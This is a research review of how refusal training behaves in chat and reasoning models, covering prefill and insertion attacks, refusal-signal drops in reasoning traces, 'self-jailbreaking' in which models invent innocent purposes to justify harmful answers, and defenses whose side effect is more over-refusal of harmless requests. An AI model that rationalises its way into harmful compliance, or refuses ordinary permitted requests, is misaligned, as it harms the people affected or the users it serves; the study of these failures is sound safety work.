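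They measured depth by how much training lowered the log probability of each token in an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with the staged version. In natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so standard preference training also affects tokens well past the opening. Yet when given the start of a harmful reply, the standard models still gave harmful replies in about 45% of cases on average, and the staged ones in about 23%. Evidently, a model can still produce other unsafe wordings after training makes particular ones unlikely. Over-refusal stayed at or near zero.

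Lyu and colleagues object that depth is an incomplete goal, since a reply can turn harmful at any point, even after a long, proper refusal. To test this, they inserted a harmful passage at a random place inside a refusal and let the model continue. They compared three kinds of further training for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful continuations after 25 and after 100 harmful tokens.

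| Further training | Harmful tokens at the start | Harmful tokens inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 / 84.3 | 76.6 / 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 / 20.9 | 18.4 / 34.3 |
| Refusals after a harmful insertion | 6.5 / 21.2 | 2.7 / 5.9 |

Training on additional ordinary refusals helped little in either test. Training on harmful openings helped with insertions too, but less than with openings. To train on insertions, the researchers tried 32 insertion points in each refusal and used the one after which the model was most likely to continue harmfully. This method protected best against insertions. It did no better against openings than training on openings did, and in Gemma-2-9B it did clearly worse. The results support the objection to making depth the only aim. They also suggest that models recover best from the kind of disturbance they were trained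 on.

In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) instead attribute shallow alignment to the model's internal state. They trained a probe on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat at the end of the request, where it separated harmful from safe requests with over 98% accuracy. Once the reply had a compliant opening, the same probe's accuracy dropped almost to chance. They concluded that the model's internal representation of harm fades as it writes. To fix this, they used reinforcement learning that starts from harmful openings and penalises each further harmful step. In the same model, this cut the rate of harmful replies after a supplied opening from 27.1% to zero.

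However, the signal may have changed form rather than disappeared. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on activations from many points in a reply, up to 500 tokens in. At the latest token of the text, their probes also separated harmful from harmless replies less well. The probes did much better when the researchers inserted the assistant header, a short set of marker tokens that normally comes just before a reply, with accuracy at those tokens exceeding 99.5% in several model families. Some of that accuracy may come from the harmful text already written rather than from any lasting record of the request.

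After 100 tokens of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, refused in fewer than 25% of cases. With the header inserted, it refused in over 95%, even after 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary refusal training concentrates the tendency to refuse at the header tokens, because refusals in the training data always come straight after them. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues similarly that, because refusals have such uniform openings, reasoning models can learn to produce them from simple cues such as role markers. Training may then stop improving the model's grasp of what makes a request harmful. This part of the argument rests on a simplified model of training.

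Other researchers accept that a few tokens determine the reply and try to choose those tokens well. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short assessment of the user's intent, then the label COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct label only if a reply follows. A related system, *SafeThinker* (2026), sorts requests by risk before the model answers and reserves extra reasoning for the uncertain ones.

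On five sets of harmful conversations, Ma and colleagues' method raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers wrote the label REFUSE into the output of models without the extra training, every reply was safe, much as base models had looked safe after "I apologize, but I cannot". Removing the label weakened the method more than removing the assessment did.

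The training also increased over-refusal, which on one test rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. The protection remained shallow in the original sense. When the researchers added the start of a harmful answer after REFUSE, safety declined as that start grew longer, and in Qwen the training made only a small difference. During this training, Qwen3-8B wrote its usual reasoning trace before the label, so a reasoning model can learn to decide whether to refuse at a fixed point between the trace and the reply.

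### From direct answers to reasoning traces

If refusal training is shallow, there is a simple argument that it will not transfer to reasoning models:

1. Refusal training on direct answers acts mainly at the first token of the answer.
2. A reasoning model begins with a trace, so the first token it writes is not the first token of its answer.
3. No other training makes the model refuse in the trace.

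It would follow that a reasoning model starts on a harmful request without the step at which it learned to decline.

The evidence for the first premise is good for the open chat models in these experiments, although preference training also affects later tokens. But a direct answer starts immediately after the assistant header, so we can't tell from the training examples whether the model has learned to refuse after the header or at the start of the answer. If it has learned to refuse after the header, the tendency should appear at the start of the reasoning trace, where the model has usually learned to write something like "Okay, the user wants". If it has learned to refuse at the start of the answer, the tendency should appear only after the trace ends.

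The second premise is true by the definition of a reasoning model, but by itself it doesn't rule out a late refusal, because the model could still open its answer with "I'm sorry". By then, though, the whole trace is part of its input. The tendency to continue a text as it began, which sustains a refusal in chat, would also make the model more likely to write an answer that carries out a plan in the trace. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this on reasoning traces, but it is at least compatible with Yin and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal falls sharply at the end of the trace.

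The same tendency can also make refusal more likely. A reasoning trace that includes "this would be fraud" resembles the refusal openings that Qi and colleagues supplied to base models, which mostly stayed safe afterwards. Refusal then depends in large part on whether anything leads the model to write such a sentence.

The third premise is therefore the contested one, and it is plainly false for some models. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, learned to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought, first from examples and then through rewards. Nguyen and colleagues found that training a model on reasoned safety decisions gives it a different refusal direction from those produced by ordinary fine-tuning or preference training. The premise is more plausible for distilled models with no documented safety training, unless they learned to refuse from the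 larger model.

Refusal might also carry over to the reasoning trace without any training on traces. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that activations at the first token of a trace already strongly predict whether the model's final response will be a refusal. The decision would then come before the reasoning, much as it does in chat. The paper leaves open which stage of training produces this early signal. If refusal training on direct answers produces it, that training reaches the trace and the argument fails at its third premise. If later training on traces produces it, the argument could still hold for models that never had that later training.

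An internal signal that a reply is harmful doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. In a distilled DeepSeek model, Zhang and colleagues found that a probe at the inserted header identified harmful replies almost perfectly, as in the other models, but inserting the header restored refusal less reliably.

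## Where the refusal signal drops in a reasoning trace

Two groups of researchers measured a refusal signal token by token in the same three models and found that it drops at opposite ends of the reasoning trace. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that the signal collapses at the first token. Yin and colleagues found that it stays high through most of the trace and collapses at the last few tokens. The three models, R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B, are distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and named for their size in billions of weights.

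### A fall at the first token

Yang and colleagues compared each reasoning model with a chat model from the same family, such as R1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and took their measure of refusal from the chat models. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find the heads that matter most for refusal, the researchers paired harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones and ranked the heads by how much they affected whether a reply would start with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I'm sorry". They then switched off the 200 highest-ranked heads and recorded how the activations changed at each layer. Reversing the typical change at layer l gave that layer's refusal vector, vₗ.

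The refusal signal at token t is the average projection of the model's activations onto these vectors:

S(t) = (1/L) · Σₗ hₗ(t) · vₗ

Here L is the number of layers and hₗ(t) is the activation at layer l. A higher value means a stronger refusal signal. The vectors come from chat models but also affect the reasoning models. Adding them lowered R1-8B's harmful compliance rate from 45% to 21%, and subtracting them raised it to 75%. In R1-7B, adding them lowered the rate from 59% to 27%, and subtracting them raised it to 87%.

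While the two kinds of model read a harmful request, their signals were fairly similar. At the first generated token, the chat model's signal stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped sharply, which the researchers call onset refusal collapse. To measure it, they took the gap between the models, G(t) = S_chat(t) − S_reasoning(t), and calculated how much it widened between the last token of the input (t = −1) and the first generated token (t = 0):

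R = [G(0) − G(−1)] ÷ M

M is the average absolute value of the four signals. Suppose the chat model's signal is 4 at both tokens and the reasoning model's falls from 3 to −1. The gap widens from 1 to 5 and M is 3, so R is 4/3, or 133%. Because R uses the change in the gap, a constant difference between the two models doesn't produce a positive score. But R would also be positive if the reasoning model's signal stayed at 3 and the chat model's rose from 4 to 8, so interpreting R requires looking at each model's curve too.

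| Reasoning model | Chat model | Average R on 100 harmful requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 189% | 180–200% |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | 15–25% |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 100% | 91–109% |

The gap widened in all three pairs, but by very different amounts. A larger R doesn't mean that a model is less safe. R1-7B has by far the smallest R, yet it complied with 49.2% of harmful requests on StrongReject, a standard test set, compared with 37.4% for R1-8B. Much of R1-7B's compliance probably comes from something other than the drop at the first token.

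The drop may also partly reflect how traces begin. R1-8B's signal dropped at the first token on harmless requests too, though R1-7B's stayed comparatively stable. Nearly all traces open with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including those that end in refusal. In one analysis, these two words together received almost all the probability at the final layer. The researchers chose the heads for how they affected the choice between "Sure" and "I", so their measure probably depends in part on whether the model is starting a direct refusal. A trace that starts with "Okay" could therefore score low even if the model refuses several hundred tokens later.

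Yang and colleagues also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributed to an output, to find which words in a request lead to these openings. In the reasoning model, the most influential instruction or formatting token, such as "Write", had about 3.3 to 3.5 times the influence of the most influential harmful word. In the chat model, the ratio was about 1.9 to 2.2. The harmful words still ranked high in the reasoning model, even slightly higher than in the chat model, so the harmful subject seems to influence the opening, but less than the request to produce something does. The ratio was similar whether the reasoning model later refused or complied, which again suggests that the opening alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

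### Changing how the trace begins

Yang and colleagues tested whether the opening of the trace affects the final answer by forcing it to begin with a phrase about safety, from one to eight tokens long. In a separate test, they added the refusal vectors to the activations at the first generated token, without forcing any words. The table gives harmful compliance rates on StrongReject, in percent.

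| Change at the start of the trace | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 37.4 |
| The single token "Safety" | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Safety phrases of two to eight tokens | 15.7–27.8 | 3.5–10.5 |
| Refusal vectors added | 15.0 | 7.4 |

One token removed more than half of R1-7B's harmful compliance and almost nine-tenths of R1-8B's, and longer phrases weren't consistently better. But every phrase also made safety the subject of the trace, so the improvement could have come from either a restored refusal signal or the change of topic. The added vectors are better evidence for the first explanation, because they worked about as well without putting new words into the trace. However, the researchers added them only at the first token, so the experiment doesn't show that this position matters more than later ones.

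The rest of a reasoning trace's first sentence can affect compliance more than its first word. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave R1-8B the same harmful request with several different opening sentences, all beginning "Okay, so". One opening treated the question as something the model itself wanted to work out, and 15 continuations from it had an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1. Another described someone else asking the question, and its continuations scored 0.00.

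Yang and colleagues used their finding to develop a fix called SafeToken. It adds one artificial token to the end of the input, and training changes only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. For R1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers, and training on 1,000 examples takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The table shows error rates, in percent, before and after adding SafeToken. WildJailbreak contains requests disguised to get past refusals. The XSTest column includes both harmless requests that the model refused and harmful ones that it answered.

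| Model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 49.2 → 4.8 | 52.7 → 24.9 | 13.2 → 37.2 |
| R1-8B | 37.4 → 2.2 | 50.8 → 23.2 | 5.2 → 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 → 0.0 | 39.8 → 16.4 | 1.6 → 11.2 |

Errors on XSTest rose in every model, and since SafeToken makes models refuse more, the increase is very likely over-refusal. In R1-7B, the increase is large enough to be a serious drawback. The effect on other abilities was mixed. R1-7B's score on a mathematics test rose from 78.4% to 82.0%, while Qwen3-8B's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 53.5% to 46.0%. Some methods that retrain the whole model, such as STAR-1, reduced harmful compliance slightly more than SafeToken did.

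The token's position mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained a token in the same way but put it before the user's request, R1-8B complied with 41.9% of StrongReject requests and R1-7B with 64.9%. Both models complied more often than they did with no added token. SafeToken's weaker results on disguised requests also fit the researchers' account. The researchers suggest that a disguise can stop a model from recognising harm, which leaves no refusal signal to preserve at the start of the trace.

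### A fall at the last tokens

Yin and colleagues measured refusal with a probe trained on the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the final token before the answer, after the markers that close the trace. The 256 training examples were harmful requests that the model had refused and ordinary requests that it had answered. The probe predicted refusal with over 95% accuracy on held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to every token, from the start of the request to the end of the trace, and called its output the refusal score.

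In models with poor safety results, the score rose gradually, levelled off and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are mostly the fixed markers that end the trace. This fall, which the researchers call the refusal cliff, was larger in deeper layers. Before the fall, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family. The researchers concluded that the models detect the harm and are on course to refuse, but that something suppresses the refusal just before the answer.

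The low score at the end is easier to interpret than the high score before it. In the probe's training set, all the refused examples were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so the probe could have learned to detect harm, refusal or a mixture of both. At the final token it must detect more than harm, because it gives low scores to harmful requests that the model goes on to answer. But the researchers never trained it on tokens in the middle of a trace, so a high score there might show only that the trace is discussing something harmful.

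The reasoning versions of Phi-4 and Qwen3 showed little or no cliff, and in some cases the score rose at the end. These models refuse harmful requests more reliably, so an accurate probe should give them high scores just before the answer. Their results therefore don't independently support the suppression account, but they show that a long trace and its closing markers don't lower the score in every reasoning model.

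Since the closing markers are always the same, a fall that occurs only on some requests must depend on earlier text, and attention heads are the main route by which such information reaches the current token. Yin and colleagues calculated what each head added to the activations at the point of the fall and ran that contribution through the probe by itself:

s = w · Δh + b

Here Δh is the head's contribution, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and constant. A small number of heads, mainly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score. The researchers call these heads refusal suppression heads.

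They then set the output of these heads to zero, using cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10% to choose which heads to disable. At 3%, harmful compliance fell below 10%, and at 10% the refusal score more than doubled. They didn't generate answers at the 10% setting, because disabling many heads can make a model's text incoherent.

This is good evidence that the heads contribute to harmful answers, but weaker evidence that they suppress an existing intention to refuse. They could instead be passing on reasons to comply from the trace, such as the assumptions that *Self-Jailbreaking* describes, in which the model decides that users mean no harm. The experiment also didn't measure over-refusal. Yin and colleagues warn that disabling a head may damage other abilities, because one activation can serve several tasks, and that the rest of a model can partly compensate for a missing component.

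They propose a more practical use of the cliff: choosing training examples. For each request in a safety training set, they subtract the final refusal score from the highest score in the trace, then train on the requests with the largest difference. They call this method Cliff-as-a-Judge. The alternatives in the table choose examples by keywords or with another language model as judge. Each cell gives the result for R1-8B followed by R1-7B, in percent. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, and higher scores are better.

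| Examples used for training | Harmful compliance, JailbreakBench | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| All, about 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| Chosen by keywords, about 21,600 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
| Chosen by a language model, about 5,600 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
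| Largest fall in refusal score, 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

Training on 700 examples removed most of the harmful compliance and preserved general ability slightly better than training on the larger sets. The table doesn't include a random sample of 700 for comparison, so it's unclear how much of this success comes from the selection method. SafeToken needed only 1,000 examples, which weren't selected by refusal score, so small sets may often be enough.

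### Whether both findings can be true

The two groups measured different things, even though both call the result refusal.

| | Yang and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the measure | Heads that influence the first word of a chat model's reply | The reasoning model's activations just before its answer |
| Layers | Average over all layers | Mainly the last layer |
| Baseline | A chat model from the same family | Earlier tokens in the same run |
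| Place of the fall | First token of the trace | Last few tokens of the trace |

These findings are compatible. The signal could fall when the trace opens with "Okay", recover as the trace discusses the harm, and fall again at the closing markers. The gradual rise that Yin and colleagues observed fits this sequence. They reported no collapse at the start of the trace, which their probe also covered, but they rescaled traces of different lengths to a common 0–100 range and averaged them. Averaging this way could easily hide a drop at a single token. To establish the whole sequence, researchers would have to find both falls with one measure in the same runs.

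Successful repairs don't show which drop in the refusal signal matters more, because if a harmful answer depends on a chain of steps, interrupting any of them can prevent it. Changing the opening of a trace affects everything the model writes afterwards. In R1-8B, SafeToken raised the refusal signal throughout the later trace as well as at its start. Disabling attention heads at the end changes how the model uses a trace it has already written.

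*Beyond a Single Direction* reports an experiment on R1-8B that helps separate the effect of the model's activations from the effect of the trace's text. The researchers took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused and steered its activations towards compliance, using one direction computed at the end of the request and another computed at the end of the trace. When they kept the original trace and let the model rewrite only its answer, it complied with 39% of requests under the first direction and 43% under the second. When they used the end-of-request direction and let the model rewrite its trace too, it complied with 94%. Without steering, the model still complied with 48% of requests when given those rewritten traces.

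Neither direction alone accounts for refusal in this model, because refusal also depends on the words of the trace. An early change in activations could therefore have a large effect, since it also changes the text that the answer will depend on. In the same experiment, removing the trace while steering raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so the original traces had been supporting refusal. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that cutting traces short led to more refusals. The difference may come from the requests. *Beyond a Single Direction* used only requests that the model had refused, and the traces for those requests tended to give ethical reasons for refusing.

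The compliance rates in the two main studies are hard to compare. On JailbreakBench, Yang and colleagues reported 45% for R1-8B and 59% for R1-7B before any change, while Yin and colleagues reported 32.0% and 31.2%. The studies judged responses with different versions of a safety classifier, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the distilled models were built from

The word "collapse" suggests that a model had a refusal signal at the start of its replies and then lost it. Only a comparison with an earlier version of the same model could show this. Yang and colleagues compared the reasoning models with chat models from the same family, which are not necessarily earlier versions of them.

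DeepSeek, which made the distilled models, says that R1-8B started from Llama-3.1-8B, R1-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-14B from Qwen2.5-14B. None of these names includes "Instruct", the label for versions trained to follow instructions as an assistant. Yamaguchi and colleagues agree about R1-8B and R1-7B, but other sources differ. NVIDIA's model page, *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, lists the Instruct version of Llama as R1-8B's base. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1 (2025)*, a survey of reasoning models, lists a mathematics version as the source of R1-14B. Yang and colleagues say that R1-7B came from the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

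| Model | Starting model, according to DeepSeek | Chat model used for comparison | Other account of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (NVIDIA) |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (Yang and colleagues) |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-14B (*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*) |

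If the developer's own account is right, and it is the best evidence here, none of the three comparisons is a before-and-after test. R1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained separately from the same base model, one on reasoning traces and the other as a chat assistant. R1-7B is less closely related to its comparison model, because its starting model had also received extra training in mathematics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that R1-7B wasn't trained from the chat model they compared it with, but argue that the two share a base family.

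A weak refusal signal at the start of R1-8B's trace may therefore mean that the model never learned to refuse there. Distillation may have made it refuse more. The base Llama-3.1-8B complied with 65.5% of harmful requests in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, while R1-8B complied with 35% to 45% in three tests by Yang and colleagues. The requests and judges differ, so the comparison is rough, but the added refusals could have come from DeepSeek-R1's samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts.

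The steering results partly answer this objection. Vectors from the chat models changed how often the reasoning models refused, so the two kinds of model share some relevant internal structure, perhaps from the base model. But this doesn't show that the reasoning models ever had a strong refusal signal at the start of their replies.

The 70-billion-weight DeepSeek distillation allows a proper before-and-after comparison. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) lists it as the only one of the distillations that started from an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that the overall safety score in Chinese fell from 87.4% before distillation to 82.6% after it. R1-8B scored 76.5%, higher than the 69.2% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that is a related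 model and not the one R1-8B started from. Comparisons with a related model can make distillation look beneficial or harmful, depending on which model is chosen. These scores measure behaviour on one test set and don't show where in a trace a refusal signal drops.

Pathmanathan and Huang also found evidence that the starting model matters. They trained six chat models on reasoned safety decisions written by larger reasoning models, then compared each with its own earlier version. A trained model's predictions and activations tended to be closer to the earlier version's when it gave an unsafe answer than when it gave a safe one. Choosing the answer least similar to the earlier version from a set of eight reduced harmful compliance by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets. Some of this similarity is expected, because the training examples had been filtered for safety and so changed safe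 answers the most.

The objection is less serious for the late drop, because Yin and colleagues compare different points in the same model's run. R1-8B's score is high in the middle of the trace and low at the end, whatever model it started from. The model's history still matters for their explanation, since a model must acquire a tendency to refuse before anything can suppress it. That history also affects how many independent cases they have. They list Skywork-OR1 among the models trained by reinforcement learning, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that its 7-billion-parameter version was built on R1-7B.

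## How models reason from recognising harm to complying

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined what reasoning models write in their traces before giving harmful answers, which a falling refusal signal doesn't show. They found that the models often note that a request is harmful, then think of an innocent purpose for it and comply. For the payroll request, a model might write that impersonating a colleague is fraud, suggest that the user may be testing the office's security, and then forge the email, even though the user never mentioned a test. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model supplies the kind of excuse that people use to get around refusals.

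### Refusal after harmless reasoning training

The researchers tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Developers had trained these models to reason by using harmless problems, mostly in mathematics, code and science, through imitation, reinforcement learning or both. On the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject, the reasoning models complied 60% to 95% of the time, while the models from which they were trained complied less than 5% of the time.

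The distilled R1 models may have started from base models without refusal training, so s1.1-7B is a better comparison. It started from a finished chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. It complied with 80.2% of the requests.

The scoring also makes the rates look high. GPT-5 graded each final answer from 1 to 5, and Yong and Bach counted anything above 1 as harmful, including answers graded 2 for offering only vague general guidance. On the same requests, Yang and colleagues measured much lower rates for R1-7B and R1-8B, two of the nine models. The same grading applied to the starting models, so it can't explain the increase, but some of the new harmful answers may contain little usable help.

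A case counted as self-jailbreaking if the answer was harmful and the model reasoned its way out of refusing in at least one sentence of the trace. GPT-5 identified these sentences, and Yong and Bach checked it against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. They agreed with 93.9% of its positive verdicts, and it found 93.0% of the traces they had marked. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so many harmful answers came without such reasoning.

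In its reasoning trace, a model might excuse complying by assuming that the user meant well, that the question was hypothetical or for a story, that the answer would be educational, or that the law allowed an exception. The researchers found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in s1.1's training data, so the model evidently didn't copy its excuses from the reasoning examples.

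Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently described the same pattern but defined it more broadly, to include traces in which the model recognises the harm and concludes that a warning will be enough. On 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, this broader category covered nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 invented an innocent purpose in 41% of its self-jailbreaks, or about 38% of all its unsafe answers. That is within Yong and Bach's range, but the two results are hard to compare because WildJailbreak's requests are disguised.

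In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach found, the model correctly stated in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. This figure was bound to be high, because they had told GPT-5 to look for cases where a model clearly understands the harm but makes excuses. When they asked the models directly whether each StrongReject request was safe or unsafe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. But all of these requests are harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

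Better evidence comes from a test that included harmless requests. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-weight model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-weight one. A probe on the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, so the training had not erased the information that a request is harmful.

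### Compliance and perceived harm inside the model

To see how an excuse affects a model internally, Yong and Bach computed two directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that s1.1-7B was trained from. They gave it 100 safety-related questions under pairs of opposite instructions. For the compliance direction, the instructions were to always help or always decline. For the perceived-harm direction, they were to judge every request unsafe or every request safe. Like a refusal direction, each direction is the difference between the average activations under the two instructions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they are nearly unrelated.

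The score for a direction at layer l is

s_l = (h_l · v_l) ÷ ‖V‖

Here h_l is the model's activation at the last token of a sentence, v_l is the direction at that layer, and ‖V‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining the directions from all layers.

At the end of the request, before any reasoning, the compliance score was strongly negative in the chat model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B, so much of the change comes before the model writes any justification for complying. The perceived-harm score at that point is harder to interpret, because the requests looked safe when the researchers computed the direction from reply tokens but harmful when they computed it from request tokens.

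Changes during the trace were more consistent. Yong and Bach measured the scores for perceived harm and compliance before and after each sentence. In one trace, the model first wrote that a request for help with a website promoting hatred might be illegal. When it then wrote that the user might be curious, writing a story or doing research, perceived harm fell and compliance rose. The fall in perceived harm appeared with either version of the direction.

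These shifts might have come from the preceding text rather than the excuse. To test this, the researchers took 102 hand-labelled cases, stopped the model at the excuse, and had it rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking. They left everything before that sentence unchanged.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
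| Replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

The excuse clearly changes both scores. The researchers then used steering to test whether the scores affect the answer. Without steering, about 90% of s1.1-7B's answers after an excuse outlined how to carry out the request. Adding the perceived-harm direction just after the excuse made the model refuse more often, and adding it more strongly increased refusals further. Subtracting the compliance direction also increased refusals.

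This shows that raising perceived harm can restore refusal, even late in a trace. It doesn't prove that a fall in perceived harm normally causes compliance, because a strong enough intervention might produce a refusal regardless of why the model was complying. A more direct test would replace the excuse, let the model finish and count the refusals, whereas the replacement experiment compared only activations.

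### Could the model simply have forgotten to refuse?

Training a model on something new can overwrite weights that an older skill depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is a simpler explanation for the lost refusals.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without teaching it to write long reasoning traces. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, training on harmless dialogue summaries had this effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems. *DataShield* (2026) attributes the loss of safety from ordinary harmless instruction data mainly to a general rise in compliance. This explanation fits well with s1.1-7B's high compliance score before its trace begins.

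Yong and Bach argue that their models haven't simply forgotten their safety training, because they still recognise harm. But a model could forget to refuse without forgetting what is harmful, since it represents refusal and harmfulness partly separately. Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse. Before the reasoning training, the probe did better in some layers than always guessing the more common outcome, but afterwards it did no better in any layer. The tendency to refuse may have disappeared, or the outcome may now be settled later, while the model writes the trace. The second possibility fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that harmful answers were concentrated among those with extended thinking.

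Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the results of experiments that vary the reasoning but keep the subject the same. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports training three base models on 20,000 mathematics problems, with either long reasoning traces or only the final worked solutions. Compliance with harmful requests rose much more after training with traces. Rationalising patterns appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. If learning mathematics had simply displaced refusal, both kinds of training should have weakened it by similar amounts.

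That comparison has two weaknesses. The traces added a lot of text, so training on them may have changed the weights more. The experiment also started from base models, which had no refusal training to undo, although they often gave short refusals anyway.

To control for length, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, had a language model rewrite mathematical reasoning in two versions of similar length. One contained shortcuts, such as confirming a first answer without checking it, and the other avoided them. Training on the version with shortcuts increased harmful compliance in all eight models, while training on the other version reduced it in five. In Qwen3-4B, harmful compliance rose by 22.2 percentage points with the shortcuts and fell by 5.7 without them. When the researchers instead trained models to copy passages from mathematics problems, harmful compliance hardly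 changed.

These results are evidence against the idea that all new training weakens refusal equally, but they don't entirely rule out forgetting. Yan and colleagues found that neurons important for safety changed more than others during mathematics training, and that the overlap between safety and reasoning in those neurons was closely related to forgetting. The kind of reasoning in the examples may determine how much of its refusal behaviour the model forgets.

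Another test keeps the weights the same by using Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Two groups compared harmful compliance in both modes. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used different requests and a different judge from Yan and colleagues, so the percentages in the table are best compared within each pair of columns.

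| Qwen3 model | Latif and colleagues, no trace | Latif and colleagues, trace | Yan and colleagues, no trace | Yan and colleagues, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 | – | – |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 | – | – |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| 32B | – | – | 7.6 | 23.1 |

Every model complied more often when it wrote a trace, though Latif and colleagues' difference for the 8B model was not statistically significant. Each model has the same weights with and without a trace, so forgetting could explain the difference only if training had damaged refusal more in one mode than in the other. But the differences are much smaller than the increases Yong and Bach reported. In these models, reasoning before the answer adds to harmful compliance but doesn't cause most of it.

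Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, whose developers released the model at each stage of training. The base model complied with 39.0% of one set of harmful requests, the finished chat version with 3.9%, and the finished reasoning version with 7.6%. The two finished versions had different training data, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Still, a reasoning model can refuse most harmful requests at the end of training.

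Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, concluded that reasoning masks refusal and doesn't erase it, because small changes to a finished model could bring refusal back. Adding a safety prompt to the input lowered R1-8B's harmful compliance from 29% to 1% on one test and from 33% to 17% on another. Harmful compliance also fell clearly when they removed the neurons most active in reasoning, except those that were also important for safe replies. Removing neurons at random made no difference.

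The safety prompt is weak evidence for this, because a model might follow a new instruction to be safe even if nothing remained of its earlier training. The neuron experiment is stronger evidence, but the researchers chose which neurons to protect using requests from AdvBench, which was also one of their two tests. They also describe the R1 models as built on models without safety alignment, so whatever they uncovered may have come from the distillation samples or from ordinary text.

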